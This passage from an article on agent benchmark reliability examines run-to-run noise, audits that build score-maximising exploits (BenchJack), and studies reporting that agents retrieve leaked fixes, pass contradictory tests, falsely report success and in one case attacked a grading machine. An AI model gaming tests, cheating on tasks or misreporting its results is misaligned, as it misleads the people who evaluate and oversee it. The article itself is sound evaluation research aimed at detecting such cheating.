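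Because both agents answered the same questions, a paired comparison would be more precise. It uses only the questions that one agent got right and the other got wrong. If one agent alone answers $b$ questions correctly and the other alone answers $c$, the lead is $b-c$ questions and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}$. With $b=15$ and $c=10$, the lead of five has a standard error of five and could easily be chance. With $b=6$ and $c=1$, the lead is still five, but the standard error is only 2.6. Both cases can produce the same total scores, so papers need to publish their results for each question.

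An agent's attempts also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation remained even when the models always picked the most probable token, because the software that runs them isn't perfectly repeatable. In one pair of such runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a phrase. One run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

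With the typical variation they measured, developers need about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and 36 runs for a 1-point gain. Smaller benchmarks are noisier, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 3.3 points on 103 similar tasks. Li and colleagues based their scores on three runs, which reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but they don't report the spread. More runs also can't remove the error that comes from having few questions.

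Scores on a single long task can vary enormously between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Averages can hide this unreliability. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. Training that made an agent more dependable should raise the percentage of tasks it solves every time.

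Chance affects training as well as testing. Two copies of a model trained on the same data with different random seeds can behave differently, so developers need to train and test several copies.

### What the benchmarks would allow

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts with BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks. BenchJack maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for known types of flaw, and then builds an exploit meant to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and can use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

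BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks it examined, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and Terminal-Bench, and reached near-perfect scores on nine. It reported 219 flaws. The most damaging were in a benchmark's overall design and exposed almost every task. In some benchmarks, the agent and the scoring program share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring. In others, the scoring program relies on output that the agent can alter, or the agent can reach the reference answers.

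One round of patches blocked nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones. The exploitable share of tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle on four benchmarks with sounder designs, and after three rounds the exploitable share was below 10% on all of them. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning BenchJack found no more exploits, though others may exist. Patches helped much less where the agent and the scoring program shared an environment, because fixing that flaw requires a redesign.

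These results show what an agent could exploit but not what trained agents do, because BenchJack had instructions to cheat and read access to the scoring code, and an agent under test normally has neither.

An agent can sometimes score well without looking for a flaw in the benchmark. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes an earlier audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. The benchmark checks whether the final database matches the expected one, so an agent can pass some tasks without changing the database, presumably those where the right response was to change nothing. Training that made an agent give up more often could therefore raise its score on these tasks. The audit found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven of ten benchmarks.

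### What agents do when a shortcut is open

Cursor, which sells an AI coding product, used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). The auditing model couldn't see which attempts had passed. In 63% of the successful ones, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web and sometimes in the project's history, a leak that Poolside had also found.

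Cursor then removed the history and restricted the network to package downloads. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The table gives the points each model lost on that benchmark and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 | under 1 |
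| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 | 7.5 |

Successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score on SWE-bench Pro ($0.63\times87.1$), but its score fell by only 14 points when network access was restricted. The agent could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without the fix. Retrieving an answer therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks the skill, but it makes the original score a poor measure of that skill. The fall in score is imperfect evidence too, because restricting the network can hinder legitimate work and a model may still reproduce a fix from its training data.

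Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons, and Jain recommends Cursor's own benchmark in the same article. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes bias in the company's favour less likely. The size of the problem depends on the set-up. Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a repair that removed later history from SWE-bench, and agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since rebuilt SWE-bench Pro with countermeasures against observed exploits.

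Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, counted attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones. They tested three open models with and without network access. They also tested an added instruction to develop an original solution from the provided files. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. DeepSWE is a benchmark of original tasks written to test agents.

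| Benchmark and set-up | Score | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs that passed after a successful shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, network open | 89.6% | 90.1% | 72.1% |
| Multilingual, network closed | 76.9% | 91.0% | 26.3% |
| Multilingual, network open, instruction added | 76.9% | 13.8% | 5.7% |
| DeepSWE, network open | 62.2% | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| DeepSWE, network closed | 57.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
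| DeepSWE, network open, instruction added | 59.9% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, closing the network lowered the score by almost 13 points but didn't reduce the agent's attempts to cheat. The instruction lowered the score by the same amount and prevented most of those attempts. On DeepSWE, the agent tried shortcuts in three quarters of runs but rarely gained from them, so a benchmark score can be nearly accurate even when the agent often tries to cheat.

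Ludwig and colleagues also count code that a model reconstructs from memory as a shortcut, which may explain some of the 26.3% that remained with the network closed. Three model judges voted on each run. They agreed with human reviewers about attempts 87.8% of the time, though the reviewers checked only this model's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual.

### Optional shortcuts in the data

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts that agents could ignore. An agent writes a program that predicts values in a table, and tries to improve its score on a public test set. A hidden test set, which lacks the shortcut, then shows whether the improvement was real. In one task, every row belongs to an entity $e$, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

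$$y=\beta^\top x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the row's measured features, $\beta$ is a fixed set of weights that a program can learn, and $b_e$ is an offset shared by all rows from the same entity. The public test set contains the same entities as the training data, so a program can estimate $b_e$ by averaging the entity's training rows. The hidden set contains only new entities, so those averages don't help there.

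Two model judges classified 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%). On the prediction tasks, error rose by a median of 1.005 from the public set to the hidden set in flagged runs and by 0.012 in the others. Explicitly warning agents against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

Averaging an entity's past values isn't always cheating. A company that makes predictions about existing customers would want its program to do this. Agents that weren't warned knew only that they should improve the public score, so the 54.0% rate with the warning is better evidence that agents will take a shortcut they have reason to think is wrong. Whether or not this is cheating, BAITBENCH shows that a public score can improve much more than performance on new cases.

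### Looking for a tendency to cheat

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents look for a published answer even when there is none to find. Gui used 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, none of them part of a public benchmark, then removed later project history, blocked the network and made the files read-only. Nearly every model still searched for the answer in at least some runs, mostly on tasks at the edge of its ability. Some of the actions Gui counted as searching, such as listing installed software, can also have legitimate purposes.

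Gui argues that agents learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, because several developers have seen agents find leaked fixes during training. But Gui tested only finished models, so the study can't show what training changed.

Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, made no such searches, apart from one set of package queries that Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But in Cursor's audit, the same model retrieved the fix in most of its successful attempts. Differences in prompts, permissions and effort settings may explain the conflicting results.

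A clean result on one test is weak evidence that an agent won't cheat on another. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point when Cursor closed the shortcuts, but had the highest reward-hacking rate in BAITBENCH. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

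Impossible tasks can measure cheating without a judge. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) changed the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, one new test expected 3 where the instructions implied 2. The agents could see and edit the tests but were told to put the written task first, so any pass counted as a shortcut. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team also confirmed that neither the original solution nor an empty one would pass.

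GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of similar tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, changing the prompt lowered its pass rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and report a faulty test. It may have worked so much better than BAITBENCH's warning because it gave the model an acceptable alternative to passing. Hiding the tests also nearly eliminated these passes, but it lowered performance on the ordinary tasks.

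*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that involve repairing faults in running business software. Its results show that a measured cheating rate can depend greatly on the judge. Four model judges read the same 2,272 attempts. One flagged 15.0% as suspicious or worse, and another flagged 68.3%. The share they placed in the most serious category, where an agent planned to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair, ranged from 0% to 3.2%. In an earlier version of the tasks, an agent attacked the grading machine and ran its own code there. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a badly built environment, in which they had omitted required submission criteria.

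None of these studies compares the same model before and after training. Gui and ImpossibleBench measure tendencies in finished models, and Incident-Arena does so less reliably. BAITBENCH, Cursor's audit and the Ludwig experiments measure what such models do when they have an opportunity, while BenchJack measures only the opportunity. To find out whether training created a tendency, researchers need comparisons across training stages, like those of o3 and the Countdown models described earlier.

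### A test protocol

Developers could check a gain from preference training as follows, using the same prompts, tools and judges for the agent before and after training:

1. Run the benchmark with known shortcuts open, then rerun it with them closed. For coding tasks, this means removing later project history, restricting the network and keeping the scoring code out of the agent's reach.
2. Run an agent that does nothing and a scripted correct solution. On a task that requires action, the first should fail and the second should pass. Fu and colleagues confirmed this for all 20 of their tasks.
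3. Include impossible tasks, and count how often the agent passes them or falsely reports success.
4. Test on environments with different tools and success checks from those used in training. New tasks that use the same check may share its flaws.
5. Compare how often the agent attempts exploits and how often they succeed. People should review a sample without knowing which attempts came from the trained agent.
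6. Train several copies with different random seeds, test each more than once, and report the spread and the result for every task.

The first test is most informative when developers compare gains. Suppose an agent has these scores:

| | Shortcut open | Shortcut closed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 38% |
| After training | 60% | 45% |
| Gain | 20 points | 7 points |

The 7-point gain is the better estimate of improved skill, and the other 13 points depended on the shortcut. Cursor's audit didn't test the same model before and after training, so it couldn't separate these effects. Comparing gains also helps when a closed network makes honest work harder. If closing the network lowers the scores of both versions of the agent by the same number of points, the gain stays the same.

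A small set of impossible tasks can't rule out occasional cheating. If an agent passes none of 20 such tasks, its true pass rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. If it passes none of 100, the upper limit is about 3%. A false report of success also needs checking before anyone calls it an exploit. Fu and colleagues tested one agent in a system where a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had repaired the fault, and the success check rejected all 11. Each time, the agent had seen a brief test succeed, so it was overconfident rather than ignoring evidence of failure.

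### Which tests the preference-training papers ran

Li and colleagues tested CSO on two benchmarks and based their results on three runs. The main text of their paper doesn't report a rerun with shortcuts closed, an audit for exploits, or tests with a do-nothing agent or impossible tasks. CSO uses branch rollouts to check whether a training action can lead to a correct answer, but these don't show how the finished agent reaches its answers on the benchmarks.

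CSO's agent searches the web, so an audit would be useful to check whether it looked up benchmark answers. According to MIRI's review, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which research benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. CSO's 8-billion-parameter agent may be less likely to do this, but we can't tell from its scores alone.

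Several other preference-training papers tested agents on unfamiliar tasks. Song and colleagues tested ETO on new kinds of household and science tasks, though in the same simulators as in training. Yuan and colleagues tested Davinci-Tool on separate benchmarks, including one with real tool servers, where the gain from DPO was small. Tajwar and colleagues ran a stronger test. They trained an agent on nine kinds of tasks and measured a large gain on a tenth. That gain is good evidence of improved skill, because a shortcut specific to the training tasks is unlikely to produce it.

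These comparisons measure success on new tasks, not whether preference training made the agents more likely to exploit a flawed check. Measuring that would require exploit rates from before and after training.
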